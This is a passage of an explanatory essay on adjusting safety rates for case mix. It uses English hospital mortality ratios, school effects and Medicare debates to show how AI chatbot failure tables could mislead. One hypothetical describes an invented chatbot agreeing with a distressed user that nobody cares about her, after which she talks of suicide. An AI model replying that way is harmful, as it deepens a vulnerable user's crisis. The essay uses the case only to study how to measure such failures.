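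This shortcut doesn't work for real conversations, because normally only one product answers each request. As with the hospitals, an analyst would have to predict the risk from a model fitted to all the products' conversations together. The predictors could include the topic, the language and the user's age, but not the chatbot's reply, which is part of what she is judging. The developers would have to record these features in the same way, use the same definition of failure and have equally sensitive detectors. If one company detects twice as large a share of its failures as another, the model may overestimate the risk of the kinds of request common in the first company's product.

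The analyst would also need far more cases than the hospitals did. Around 5% of hospital patients die, so an average hospital in the English study, with about 41,000 admissions, would have roughly 2,000 deaths. At X's crude rate of 127 failures per 100,000 conversations, its developer would have to check about 1.6 million conversations to find 2,000 failures.

Privacy may be easier to protect, because once the analyst has fitted the model, each developer could apply it to its own records and publish only the numbers of conversations and failures in each risk group. With ten groups, that is twenty numbers per product. Fitting the model still requires labelled conversations from all the products, or a way to fit it without pooling the records.

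A single scale of risk also hides which kinds of conversation each product handles badly. Questions about drug doses and messages about self-harm might have the same average risk, with one chatbot failing mostly on the first and another mostly on the second. If both kinds fall into one risk group, each product's rate in that group still depends on its mix of the two, so standardizing across risk groups doesn't fully adjust for differences in use.

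## What hospital mortality tables showed about risk adjustment

English newspapers have printed adjusted death rates for individual hospitals since 2001. The tables drew attention to at least one hospital where patients were dying because of poor care. But the rates also changed with how hospitals recorded their patients' illnesses, and in about half of researchers' comparisons, hospitals with higher rates did not give worse care.

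### From a research method to league tables

The rates are standardized mortality ratios, which divide the number of patients who died by the number expected to die if national average risks applied to the hospital's own patients. Publishers usually multiply the ratio by 100, so a hospital with a ratio of 120 had 20% more deaths than expected. In *Explaining differences in English hospital death rates using routinely collected data* (1999), Jarman, Gault and colleagues calculated ratios from eight million discharges. The Dr Foster Unit at Imperial College London developed the method further, and the company Dr Foster Intelligence published the results every year. In its 2007 guide, the company called the ratios "an effective way to measure and compare clinical performance, safety and quality".

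*Using hospital standardised mortality ratios to assess quality of care* (Scott, Brand and colleagues, 2011) reports that hospitals in the UK, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States used standardised mortality ratios to monitor themselves, and that the UK and Canada also published the ratios to compare hospitals. In the United States, private organisations such as the Leapfrog Group and US News used mortality rates in their hospital ratings. The Dutch health ministry planned to make publication compulsory from 2010 but postponed this because of doubts about reliability.

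England's health service now publishes its own ratio, which counts deaths in hospital and within 30 days of discharge. NHS England's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) covers 118 trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals, and about 282,000 deaths among 9.3 million discharges in the year to March 2026. Eleven trusts had more deaths than expected, eight had fewer, and 99 were within the expected range. The publication describes a high ratio as a "smoke alarm" that calls for investigation, and warns against treating the ratio as a measure of quality or the extra deaths as avoidable.

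NHS England also ranks trusts in league tables by their average score across a range of measures, and divides them into four performance groups. Trusts at the top may gain more freedom, and those that stay at the bottom face intervention. The BBC's *Best and worst-performing NHS Trusts in England named* reports that a trust in financial difficulty can't rank above the third group, however good its care. Moorfields, a specialist eye hospital in London, topped the first list. NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework* cautions that comparing a specialist centre with a general hospital isn't always fair, and gives an example of a trust whose true rank could be from 3rd to 90th. NHS England published the latest tables on 10 September 2026.

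### When the same label means different risks

Adjustment for patients' other illnesses assumes that a recorded illness adds the same risk at every hospital. *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) illustrates the problem with this assumption using two invented hospitals that treat identical patients equally well. Each has 1,500 deaths and 1,000 patients at every level of a comorbidity score, which rises with the patient's other illnesses. Hospital A records every score correctly, but hospital B leaves out many of the illnesses.

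| Comorbidity score | Risk of death | Patients recorded by A | Patients recorded by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1,000 | 2,283 |
| 1 | 4% | 1,000 | 1,483 |
| 2 | 8% | 1,000 | 1,184 |
| 3 | 14% | 1,000 | 850 |
| 4 | 25% | 1,000 | 600 |
| 5 | 40% | 1,000 | 400 |
| 6 | 57% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Expected deaths | | 1,500 | 743 |

A's ratio is 100 and B's is 202. The crude death rates were equal, so the whole difference comes from the adjustment.

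The constant-risk fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a risk factor carries the same risk everywhere. It can mislead even if every hospital keeps perfect records. *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance* (Lilford and Pronovost, 2010) gives the example of diabetes being more dangerous in Glasgow than elsewhere. A model that used the average effect of diabetes would predict too few deaths among Glasgow's diabetic patients, and could make the city's hospitals look worse than they are.

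Mohammed and colleagues looked for the problem in about 286,000 admissions to four hospitals in the English West Midlands, whose mortality ratios ranged from 88 to 143. They took each patient's predicted risk from the Dr Foster model and tested whether each risk factor had the same effect at every hospital. Sex and deprivation did, and age very nearly did, but the effects of comorbidity and emergency admission differed between hospitals.

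The hospital with the lowest ratio had the highest average comorbidity score, 1.54, while the other three averaged about 1 or less. It recorded more diagnoses per admission, but its crude mortality and patients' length of stay did not suggest that its patients were sicker. As all four hospitals recorded more diagnoses over time, the differences between hospitals in the effect of comorbidity shrank, and they were no longer significant in the last period. That period covered only part of a year, so the test also included fewer admissions.

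Emergency admission is a more difficult case. Some hospitals admit patients with minor problems as emergencies and send them home the same day, which raises expected deaths because the model treats emergencies as high-risk. Among emergency patients at the four hospitals, 46 in 1,000 of those whose stay ended on the day of admission died, compared with 107 in 1,000 of those who stayed longer. The share with same-day stays ranged from 10.4% to 20.4%. At those death rates, increasing the share from 10.4% to 20.4% would lower the average risk of an emergency patient only from about 101 to 95 in 1,000. Same-day emergencies can therefore explain little of the difference at Mid Staffordshire, one of the four hospitals, where the extra odds of death attached to emergency admission in 2006/07 were 355% higher than the model allowed for.

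Differences in planned day cases, which carry a very low risk, may explain more of it. Poor emergency care could also have contributed. The national regulator later investigated emergency admissions at Mid Staffordshire and found that poor care had led to unnecessary deaths. Mohammed and colleagues acknowledge that no statistical test can distinguish a misleading risk factor from bad treatment of the patients who have it.

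Experience with hospital mortality tables suggests a simple way to spot risky adjustment factors, which is to ask whether the recorded value would change if the same patient went to another hospital. The patient's age, sex and home address would stay the same. Their comorbidity score might not, because it depends on which diagnoses the hospital's clerks record.

Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009), in *Monitoring mortality*, replied for the Dr Foster Unit that the invented example was extreme and that the size of the effect in practice matters more. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* (Jacques, Fotheringham and colleagues, 2013) cites a later analysis by Aylin, Bottle and Jarman, which found that leaving out comorbidity changed the ratio by more than 5 points in only 16% of trusts. This suggests that comorbidity coding accounts for few of the extreme results, although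 it could still change the ranking of hospitals with similar ratios.

### Patients who are admitted many times

The unit of exposure can also bias the ratio. The Dutch model predicted a risk of death for each admission and added up the risks, so a patient admitted seven times counted seven times towards expected deaths but could die only once. Van den Bosch, Kelder and Wagner (2011), in *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients*, linked 418,566 admissions to six Dutch hospitals between 2003 and 2007 to 240,662 patients. One patient contributed 3.1 expected deaths in six months. At one hospital, 174 patients each contributed more than one expected death, for a total of 232, but only 75 of them died.

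The hospital with the lowest mortality ratio of the six, 65, had the most readmissions per patient, 1.14. The hospital with the highest ratio, 114, had half as many readmissions per patient. Cancer patients returned three times as often at the first hospital as at the second, perhaps because the second treated more of them as outpatients. A hospital may also admit a patient once for diagnosis and again for treatment, while another would do both in one stay. The extra admission adds to the hospital's expected deaths without doubling the patient's risk.

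Across the six hospitals, the ratio was 127 for patients admitted once in the five years and 35 for those admitted more than 20 times. These figures exaggerate the bias, because a patient who dies during a first admission can never join the group with more than 20. When the researchers instead grouped admissions by their order (a patient's first, second, third and so on), the ratio stayed between 90 and 99. They still recommend adjusting for a patient's total number of admissions, but this could penalise a hospital for keeping people alive long enough to return. Counting only earlier admissions would avoid that problem, and the English model already included emergency admissions from the previous year.

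### How recording practices moved the ratio

In April 2007, Dr Foster published a mortality ratio of 127 for Mid Staffordshire for 2005/06. The trust set up a group to look into mortality, but put much of its effort into finding out whether poor record-keeping had caused the high figure. Bottle, Jarman and Aylin (2011) report in *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios* that the ratio peaked at 138 in early 2006 and then fell steadily, although the crude death rate rose slightly until early 2008. The ratio fell because expected deaths rose. The average comorbidity score went from 2.8 in 2006/07 to 4.7 in 2008/09, and Bottle and colleagues consider it unlikely that patients had become that much sicker.

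Observed deaths began to fall sharply only in the spring of 2008, when the regulator started its investigation and demanded immediate changes to emergency care. Better treatment may have contributed, but Bottle and colleagues think the fall was too large and quick for that to explain all of it. Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* notes that the 2009 Dr Foster guide listed Mid Staffordshire among the five most improved hospitals around the time the regulator called it "appalling".

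Fuller coding can be honest, since the earlier records may have left out real illnesses. But it makes a hospital look better without helping any patients, and a hospital under pressure has a reason to start with coding. Lilford and Pronovost warn that the stigma of a bad ratio encourages hospitals to upgrade their risk assessments.

The same thing happened more gradually across the country. Jacques and colleagues fitted one model to all English general hospitals from 2005 to 2010 and found that the mortality ratio fell by 24%, while the share of patients with recorded comorbidities rose from 26% to 35%. Without comorbidity in the model, the ratio fell by 18%, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement depended on those records. Most of the fall had other causes, including a real drop in deaths from 4.7 to 4.0 per 100 admissions. The fall was visible because one model covered all the years.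 Dr Foster recalculates its ratio against a new national average every year, which hides changes that affect all hospitals alike.

Administrative changes still affect the figures. NHS England reports that some trusts have moved records of same-day emergency care to a dataset that isn't used to calculate the ratio. Patients who receive this care rarely need a bed overnight, and removing their records can raise a trust's ratio.

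The choice of adjustment method can also change hospital rankings, as it did in the English rankings of Nicholl and colleagues. In one study reviewed in *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates* (Pitches, Mohammed and Lilford, 2007), three of four hospitals with unusually high mortality stopped being outliers once the analysts accounted for how many procedures each hospital performed. But of the six studies in the review that compared adjustment methods, three found that the choice made little difference. A ranking deserves more trust if it changes little under several reasonable methods than if it depends on a single model.

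### Does a high ratio mean poor care?

Even a well-adjusted ratio leaves differences that the model can't explain. Treating all of them as differences in quality is called the case-mix adjustment fallacy. Some of the variation comes from chance, unrecorded risks, and differences in how hospitals apply definitions. The editorial *Assessing the quality of hospitals* points out that the supply of hospices also matters, because people who have nowhere else to go will die in hospital.

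Pitches and colleagues reviewed 36 studies that measured both adjusted mortality and quality of care, usually judging care by whether doctors had followed accepted standards. Of the 51 comparisons in these studies, 26 (51%) linked better care to lower mortality, 16 (31%) showed no relationship, and 9 (18%) linked better care to higher mortality.

Nearly three times as many comparisons linked better care to lower mortality as found the opposite. If mortality were unrelated to quality, the two results should have been about equally common. The imbalance suggests a weak relationship, unless researchers were more likely to publish the expected result. Several studies used the same data, and three of the 26 favourable results depended on a single unusual hospital. Many studies were too small to detect a modest effect, so some of the 16 null results may have missed one.

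A weak relationship makes the ratio a poor test for bad hospitals. The review describes a simulation in which 10% of hospitals gave poor care, and 25% of deaths at those hospitals were preventable, compared with 5% elsewhere. High mortality identified 35% of the poor hospitals, and 52% of the hospitals it flagged were poor. Among 1,000 hospitals, 100 of them poor, it would flag about 67, of which 35 would be poor, and miss the other 65 poor hospitals.

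Lilford and Pronovost explain why mortality ratios are such a weak signal of avoidable deaths. An American study of malpractice found avoidable deaths in 0.25% of admissions. If about 5% of patients die, only one death in 20 is avoidable. A hospital that doubled its avoidable deaths would therefore raise its ratio from 100 to 105, a small change compared with the variation of about 60% across UK hospitals.

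Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, tested more directly whether the ratios were related to avoidable deaths. They chose 34 English trusts from across the range of ratios and had trained reviewers read the records of patients who died. The reviewers counted a death as avoidable if they thought there was at least a 50% chance that better care would have prevented it. The University of York (2015) reports the study's conclusion that the ratios do not accurately show how many deaths hospitals could have avoided.

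### The ratio as a screening signal

Bottle and colleagues accept many of these criticisms but defend the ratio as an inexpensive way to decide where to look for problems. They want hospitals to use it internally alongside other measures, checking the data first and then reading patients' records if necessary. Their main example is Mid Staffordshire. The regulator rated the trust's care as fair in 2006/07 and good in 2007/08, based largely on the trust's own assessment, while mortality alerts from the regulator and the Dr Foster Unit indicated a problem.

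Small errors in the ratio matter less for screening than for ranking. In the BMJ's online responses to *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios* (2011), the three researchers argue that it makes no difference whether a hospital scores 118 or 122, because both figures should prompt the same checks.

A funnel plot helps separate unusual hospitals from those that were merely unlucky. It plots each hospital's ratio against its size, usually measured by expected deaths, with limits showing how far chance alone could move the ratio. The limits narrow as hospitals get larger. The 95% limits run from about 80 to 120 for a hospital with 100 expected deaths, and from about 96 to 104 for one with 2,500. Many analysts prefer 99.8% limits, which only 0.2% of average hospitals should cross by chance.

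In 2008/09, 59 of 149 English trusts (40%) fell outside the plot's 99.8% limits. Chance can't explain so many, but the plot doesn't show whether the cause was care, coding or unrecorded risk. Analysts can widen the limits to allow for this extra variation, which leaves fewer hospitals to investigate but makes a bad one easier to miss. They can also pull small hospitals' estimated rates towards the average. This keeps small hospitals from filling both ends of the table by luck, but it can hide one that is dangerous.

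Death rates can also be compared for particular conditions or procedures instead of whole hospitals. Lilford and Pronovost support using them for heart surgery and other risky procedures that depend heavily on technical skill, because more of the variation should reflect the quality of treatment. But a single condition has fewer deaths. In the simulation described by Pitches and colleagues, pneumonia deaths identified only 10% of the poor hospitals. A narrower measure is useful only if its stronger link with quality makes up for the smaller number of deaths.

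A hospital-wide figure makes sense only if hospitals tend to be good or bad throughout. Lilford and Pronovost argue that they don't, since a hospital that meets one standard of care is hardly more likely to meet another. Holt, Sinha and colleagues (2014), in *Variations and inter-relationship in outcome from emergency admissions in England*, found some evidence that they do. They studied 2.4 million emergency patients across 20 conditions, counting each patient once, and found that a hospital's results for one condition were significantly associated with its results for the rest. Shared staffing or management could produce this pattern, but so could a records department that codes every ward's patients the same way.

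The strongest disagreement is about what an alert leads to. Lilford and Pronovost consider a public investigation a punishment in itself, and think investigators who expect to find faults usually find them. Mid Staffordshire had not stood out in the national survey of patients, and they suspect that other hospitals would have looked equally bad under the same scrutiny. The failures at Mid Staffordshire were real, but one confirmed alert can't show how well alerts work, because nobody investigated enough hospitals with ordinary mortality ratios in the same way. Lilford and Pronovost would rather check directly whether staff give the recommended treatment. When a check fails, the hospital knows what to fix, although collecting the evidence costs more.

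### Labels and exposure in AI incident tables

An AI incident table could be distorted in the same way if developers labelled their own conversations. If an analyst calculates expected failures for the invented chatbots X and Y from the average of their failure rates for each use, X has a ratio of 91 and Y 109, which correctly shows that X is the better product.

Now suppose Y's developer relabels 1% of all its conversations from "everyday" to "crisis", choosing ones in which nobody was in danger. If the analyst keeps using the same average rates, Y's expected failures rise from 30.8 to 41.7 per 100,000 and its ratio falls to 81. Y now looks better than X, though its replies haven't changed. Direct standardization wouldn't prevent this, because adding harmless conversations would roughly halve Y's measured failure rate in crises. With the shared mix used earlier, Y's standardized rate would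 fall from 93.0 to 60.3, below X's 77.5.

An analyst can apply the test proposed by Mohammed and colleagues by asking whether a user would get the same label if they had used a rival product. A verified age would probably pass this test, but an "in crisis" label would not if each company used its own classifier. An independent auditor could apply one classifier to samples from every product and check it against human judgments for each product separately, since it might be more accurate on some products' conversations than on others. Publishing observed and expected failures separately, with the number of conversations under each label, would also help outsiders notice a change like the one at Mid Staffordshire.

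Differences in how products divide up conversations create a problem similar to hospital readmissions. If one chatbot starts a new conversation every day and another keeps a single thread for a week, the same user's week counts as seven conversations for the first and one for the second. If the table calculates expected failures per conversation but counts each harmed user as one failure, the first chatbot gets up to seven times as many expected failures for the same harm. Counting users or messages instead would remove this distortion, provided the analyst counts failures in the same unit.

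### Where the comparison with hospitals breaks down

Death is easy to define and almost always recorded, so disputes over hospital mortality tables are mostly about the expected number of deaths. In a similar table for AI, the observed number of failures would be uncertain too, because it would depend on each company's detector. Hospitals in England also submit records to a shared national dataset, while AI companies keep theirs in different forms and publish only parts of them.

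In other ways, AI failures may be easier to interpret than hospital deaths. Most patients who die in hospital would have died even with good care, but a chatbot that produces forbidden content has failed by definition. If such failures double, the observed count doubles too, whereas a doubling of avoidable hospital deaths would raise total deaths by only 5%. This advantage disappears for outcomes with many other causes, such as suicide among chatbot users, because many of those people would have been at risk whichever product they used.

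Evaluators can also give several products exactly the same case, which no hospital can do. They can send each chatbot the same messages from a distressed user and check its replies against a written standard, much as Lilford and Pronovost want auditors to check treatment. This comparison needs no adjustment for mix, but it covers only the situations the evaluators thought to include, and fixed messages can't show how a real user would have responded to each chatbot's replies.

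## Which differences between products to adjust for

Crises make up a far larger share of conversations with the invented chatbot X than with Y. Whether to adjust for that difference depends on whether X's users or X's design caused it. The same question arises for every other difference between products.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Epidemiologists use causal diagrams to decide what to adjust for. An arrow points from a cause to its effect. In the three diagrams below, the analyst wants to know how the product affects harm to users.

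A confounder affects both which product people use and how likely they are to come to harm.

product used ← user's age → harm

Suppose teenagers prefer one chatbot and are more vulnerable than adults on any chatbot. That chatbot will have a higher crude rate even if it is as safe for every age group as its rivals, and adjusting for age corrects this. For hospital comparisons, the National Academies' *Criteria for Selecting Social Risk Factors for Application in Medicare Quality Measurement* (2016) excludes from adjustment anything through which a hospital's own performance affects its patients.

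A mediator is a step on the way from the product to the harm.

product → crisis conversations → harm

If a chatbot encourages lonely people to depend on it, and some of them have crises they would otherwise have avoided, those crises are part of the harm it causes. Comparing products only within the crisis stratum does not count these additional crises.

A collider is a common effect of the product and the harm.

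product → report to the company ← harm

Suppose two products each fail in 1% of conversations, and users of both report half of the failures. The first product has a prominent report button, and its users also report 5% of the conversations that went well. The second product's button is deep in a menu, and its users report only 0.5% of the conversations that went well. Failures then make up 9% of the reports about the first product and 50% of the reports about the second. An analyst who studied only reported conversations would think the second product was more than five times as dangerous as the first. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* warns that the size and direction of this kind of error are hard to predict.

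*The curse of dimensionality* points out that a variable can be a confounder for one question and a mediator for another. Suppose loneliness makes crises more likely, both directly and by keeping people chatting late at night. An analyst studying the effect of late-night use on crises should adjust for loneliness, but one studying the total effect of loneliness should not adjust for late-night use.

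### Over-adjustment

Over-adjustment means adjusting for something the product or its developer caused, which hides part of the effect being measured. Some statisticians use the term more broadly. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any adjustment that increases bias, including adjustment for a collider.

Suppose X has a companion persona, a character that behaves like the user's friend. Removing it cuts crises from 10% to 4% of conversations, with everyday conversations taking their place, and the failure rate for each use stays the same. X's crude rate falls from 127 to 7.6 + 20 + 40 = 67.6 per 100,000, so the developer has prevented almost half of the failures. But with the shared mix used earlier, X's standardized rate is 77.5 both before and after, because standardization gives crises the same share each time. A table adjusted for the crisis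 share would therefore not show the benefit of removing the persona or the harm of introducing it.

The crude rate has a weakness here too, because it would also fall if distressed users went elsewhere. Suppose 6,250 crisis conversations out of every 100,000 moved from X to Y. X's crude rate would fall to 68.8, almost the same as in the earlier case. But Y fails more often in crises, so the two products together would have 12.5 more failures than if those users had stayed with X. Only a study that followed the users could distinguish the two cases.

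Over-adjustment can also exaggerate an effect or reverse it. Smit and colleagues simulated data in which women with more education had a risk of breast cancer 2 percentage points higher than other women. Adjusting for smoking increased the difference to 13 points. In the simulation, education lowered women's risk by making them less likely to smoke but raised it in other ways, and the adjustment removed only the protective effect.

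The same could happen with the persona. Suppose it also helps X respond to crises, and that without it X fails 1,200 times per 100,000 crises instead of 1,000. Removing it still lowers the crude rate, from 127 to 75.6. But if the analyst holds crises at 10% of use, the rate appears to rise from 127 to 147, and she would advise the developer to keep a feature that causes more failures than it prevents.

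Smit and colleagues note that adjusting for a consequence of a mediator partly adjusts for the mediator too, so leaving the mediator out of the adjustment may not be enough. For example, if conversations in a crisis run longer, adjusting for conversation length removes some of the effect of the extra crises.

### What the developer controls

The differences between AI products fall into three groups.

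| Group | Examples | Treatment when judging the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the product acts | A user's age and country | Usually adjust |
| Set by the developer | Refusal rules, age checks, personas, the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) | Do not adjust |
| Mixed | Shares of topics, which depend on users' needs but also on marketing and features | Report results with and without adjustment |

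Courts have faced the same problem in employment discrimination cases. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), a white paper for the US health insurance programme Medicare, reports that expert witnesses usually have to leave rank and job title out of their regressions. The employer controls both and may have discriminated in assigning them. If a company refuses to promote women, comparing their pay only with that of men in the same rank will hide much of the discrimination.

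The mixed group is harder because an analyst rarely knows how much of a difference in topics the developer caused. She can still work out how large the developer's share would have to be to change the verdict. In Kitagawa's split, the mix of uses raised X's rate by 108.9 relative to Y's, while X's better performance lowered it by 15.5. If we treat every part of the mix difference as equally important, X is the more harmful product if its developer caused more than about a seventh of that difference. A regulator might be able to judge whether the developer caused more than a seventh without knowing the exact share.

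### Two questions about schools

*The Estimation of School Effects* (Raudenbush and Willms, 1995) separates two questions that school league tables often confuse. Parents want to know how well their child would do at a particular school compared with a typical one, regardless of whether the benefit comes from good teaching, able classmates or a prosperous neighbourhood. Officials who judge the staff want to know how much the school's own practice contributes, compared with schools in similar circumstances.

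In a simplified form of their model,

pupil's result = overall average + practice + context + pupil's background + chance.

A school's practice includes its teaching, leadership and use of resources, while its context includes the other pupils and the local economy. Parents care about the combined effect of practice and context, so an analyst has to adjust only for the pupil's background. Officials care about the effect of practice alone, which requires adjusting for context as well. A school in a poor area could therefore teach well and still not be the best choice for a child.

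Estimating the effect of practice is harder because few studies measure practice, and practice may vary with context. If schools in rich areas also attract the best teachers, adjusting for the area's wealth attributes some of their good teaching to the neighbourhood, so these schools look worse than they should. The opposite happens if the best teachers go to poor areas. Raudenbush and Willms cite Thailand, where an education agency assigned newly trained teachers, who were comparatively effective, to remote schools with some of the most disadvantaged pupils.

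For chatbots, the corresponding questions are which product is safer for a given user and how much harm the developer's choices cause. To answer the first, an analyst adjusts for the user's age, country and state of mind before they start using the product, but does not adjust for the product's effects on them, including any crises it helps bring about. To answer the second, the analyst adjusts for circumstances outside the developer's control, such as referrals from a health service, but not for the effects of the developer's choices, including choices about who can use the product.

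Age checks show how the answers can differ. Suppose two chatbots both fail in 20 of every 100,000 conversations with adults and 200 of every 100,000 with children. Children account for 2% of conversations on the first, which checks ages, and 15% on the second, which doesn't. The products are equally safe after adjusting for age, and that is the right answer for any user who can get into both. But the crude rates are 23.6 and 47 failures per 100,000 conversations. If the missing age check explains the whole difference in age, adjusting for age hides the fact that it roughly doubles the second product's failure rate.

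An analyst can unknowingly mix up the two questions in a single regression. Many studies fitted one line to all pupils, ignoring which school each attended, then averaged each school's deviations from it. Raudenbush and Willms show that this gives "an uninterpretable blend" of the two effects unless the school's intake makes no difference beyond each pupil's own background. An analyst who pools conversations from several chatbots should therefore estimate the risk of each kind of conversation by comparing conversations within the same product. Otherwise, if one product receives most of the crisis conversations and handles them well, the analyst will underestimate their risk.

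Developers can run randomized experiments, which schools seldom can. They can remove a persona for a randomly chosen half of new users and compare the harm per user between the halves. This measures the persona's total effect without needing to adjust for crises.

### Adjusting for patients' social disadvantage

In American health policy, people have long argued about whether to adjust for patients' poverty. Medicare penalizes hospitals when more patients return within 30 days than its model predicts. The model adjusted for age, sex and diagnoses, but not for social disadvantage. The American Hospital Association (2016) argued that social factors matter greatly and noted that in 2013 MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, had recommended adjusting the readmission penalties for them. A patient who goes home to bad housing and little healthy food may fall ill again however good the hospital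 was. The National Academies' *Accounting for Social Risk Factors in Medicare Payment* (2017) describes adjusting for social factors as an extension of the existing adjustment for illness.

Opponents of social adjustment worry that it would excuse worse care for poor patients. Ash and colleagues use race to explain the dilemma. If patients from minority groups have worse outcomes, including race in the model raises the expected number of deaths at hospitals that treat many of them, which makes those hospitals look better. Leaving race out may penalize the same hospitals for the patients they serve. HealthLeaders Media reports that a committee of the National Quality Forum, which endorses quality measures, continued to support the readmission measures without social adjustment, given the data and methods available.

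Congress chose a compromise in which Medicare compares hospitals that serve similar proportions of low-income patients. *Social Risk Adjustment Reduced HRRP Penalties for Safety-Net Hospitals*, a news report on a review of 14 studies, says that adjustment lowered penalties for hospitals that treat many poor patients. Penalties could have fallen because adjustment removed an unfair handicap or because it excused bad care, so the reduction does not settle the argument over whether to adjust.

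Estimating the effect of poverty within each hospital helps, because differences in quality between hospitals then aren't counted as effects of poverty. It doesn't help if most hospitals treat poor patients worse than rich ones. The National Academies listed fair payment, accurate reporting, better care for all patients and smaller disparities as separate goals. An adjusted rate may suit setting payments, while a separate rate for poor patients shows whether they receive worse care.

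The same dispute could arise over language in AI products. If every chatbot fails more often in Swahili than in English, adjusting for language holds each one's Swahili replies to a low standard. This is fair to a company with many Swahili-speaking users, but publishing the Swahili failure rates separately would let those users see how much worse their service is.

### Hospital volume in Medicare's model

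A second dispute concerned hospitals that treat few heart attacks. Their death rates vary greatly by chance, so the model behind Medicare's website Hospital Compare pulled its estimates for them towards the national average. *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship* (Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2010) argued that this hid the fact that these hospitals typically perform worse, and that the model should include the number of patients each hospital treats.

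In *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (2015), George, Ročková and colleagues tested the argument on records that had not been used to fit the models. They matched 1,302 patients at low-volume hospitals with 6,510 similar patients at high-volume hospitals. Within 30 days, 28.3% of the low-volume group and 19.8% of the high-volume group had died. A version of Medicare's model predicted 23.1% and 21.6%, which hides most of the gap. A model that included hospital volume predicted 28.4% and 20.7%.

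Ash and colleagues accept that volume can affect quality, since practice improves skill, but warn that quality can also affect volume. Doctors and patients may avoid a hospital with bad results, so its low volume may result from the poor care that the table is supposed to detect. Some small hospitals are good, and it would be unfair to pull their rates towards a poor average for hospitals of their size. Their patients may also be sicker in ways that the model does not capture.

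The link between hospital volume and deaths also varies by condition. Ross, Normand and Wang (2010) found lower mortality at busier hospitals for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. *The volume–outcome relationship for hip fractures* reviewed 20 studies on mortality. Eight found lower mortality at busier hospitals, ten found no association and two found the opposite.

Using volume to estimate a small hospital's own death rate reveals the higher risk there, but using it to calculate expected deaths would treat that risk as expected. In the matched study, patients at low-volume hospitals died 1.43 times as often as similar patients at high-volume hospitals. If the expected rate were the average for low-volume hospitals, their ratio of deaths to expected deaths would be close to 1. Ash and colleagues report that everyone involved rejects using volume to calculate expected deaths, and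 that the dispute is only about using it to estimate a hospital's own rate. An AI regulator could likewise use a developer's size to steady an estimate based on few conversations, without holding small developers to a lower standard.

### Labelling conversations before the reply

For hospitals, Ash and colleagues recommend calculating expected deaths only from patients' characteristics on arrival. Their example is cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly fails to pump enough blood. Shock strongly predicts death, but after admission it may result from poor care. If the model raised expected deaths for every patient who went into shock, a hospital that caused shock would escape blame.

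*Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* (Mohammed, Rudge and colleagues, 2013) proposed using measurements from around the time of admission. Unlike coded diagnoses, blood tests don't depend on the clerk who records them, and hospitals routinely check their accuracy. The paper combined blood test results with age and an early warning score, which summarizes signs such as pulse, breathing and blood pressure.

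They studied 23,248 emergency admissions to one English hospital, 5.7% of which ended in death. Their model divided patients into 17 groups with death rates from 0.2% to 60%. In the half of the data kept for testing, the model predicted a higher risk for the patient who died than for the survivor in about 85% of pairs.

The method has limits for comparing hospitals. About 30% of emergency admissions lacked a full set of measurements, perhaps because some patients were too ill for the tests and others too well to need them. The researchers accepted measurements taken up to 24 hours after admission, by which time treatment could already have affected them. They were also cautious about using the model for hospital mortality ratios.

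For chatbots, the equivalent is labeling a conversation by what the user wrote before the first reply. Suppose a user mentions a bad day, the chatbot agrees that nobody cares about her, and she begins to talk about suicide. A classifier that reads the whole transcript will label the conversation "crisis". With the average of X's and Y's rates as the reference, 1,000 such conversations add 11 expected failures if labeled "crisis" but only 0.11 if labeled "everyday". The product would be allowed a hundred times as many failures because its own replies had made the conversations dangerous.

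Many people begin with "hi", which gives a classifier that labels only the first message almost no information. Analysts could put these conversations in a separate stratum, since dropping them might remove a different kind of user from each product. Adjusting for the label also can't remove the influence of earlier conversations, or of a persona that invites people to confide in it from the start. Measuring those effects would require information about users from before they first used the product.

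### Publishing three rates

A table can report several stages of adjustment instead of only the last. *Cross-classified Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy (MAIHDA)*, a study of 43,247 heart attack patients at 68 Swedish hospitals, first gives crude death rates, which ranged from 3.45% to 17.32%. It then gives rates from successive models, the first of which allowed for chance variation at small hospitals. This narrowed the range to 6.27%–12.21% before any adjustment for patients' risk.

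AI developers could publish a crude rate, a partly adjusted rate that adjusts only for users' characteristics before they start using the product, and a fully adjusted rate that also adjusts for the mix of uses. Suppose that X's persona accounts for 6 percentage points of its crisis use, as in the earlier example, that Y has no persona, and that X's users account for every other difference between the two products' mixes of uses. The table shows estimates of how often Y would fail if it served X's users.

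| Failures per 100,000 conversations | X | Y | X ÷ Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 127 | 33.6 | 3.8 |
| Partly adjusted | 127 | 81.1 | 1.6 |
| Fully adjusted | 127 | 152.4 | 0.8 |

The partly adjusted figure for Y uses the mix that X's users would have without the persona (76% everyday, 20% advice and 4% crises). The fully adjusted figure uses X's actual mix. A person already in a crisis should use the last row or, better, the rates for crises alone. Someone choosing a chatbot for daily company should use the middle row, because it includes the crises that X's persona would add. A regulator would also need the crude rates, since adjusting for users' ages could hide the effect of weak age checks.

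If each company could publish only one comparison, X's developer would choose the last row and Y's developer would choose the first. A rule requiring companies to publish all three comparisons and list what each adjusts for would remove that choice.

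## Crash rates of automated vehicles after adjustment

Researchers can adjust the crash rates of automated cars with real data, because exposure can be measured in miles and police record many of human drivers' crashes. Most of the safety advantage Tesla reported for its driver-assistance system disappeared when a researcher adjusted for the roads where people used it. Waymo's driverless taxis still crash far less often than human drivers after similar adjustments.

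### Tesla's Autopilot and the type of road

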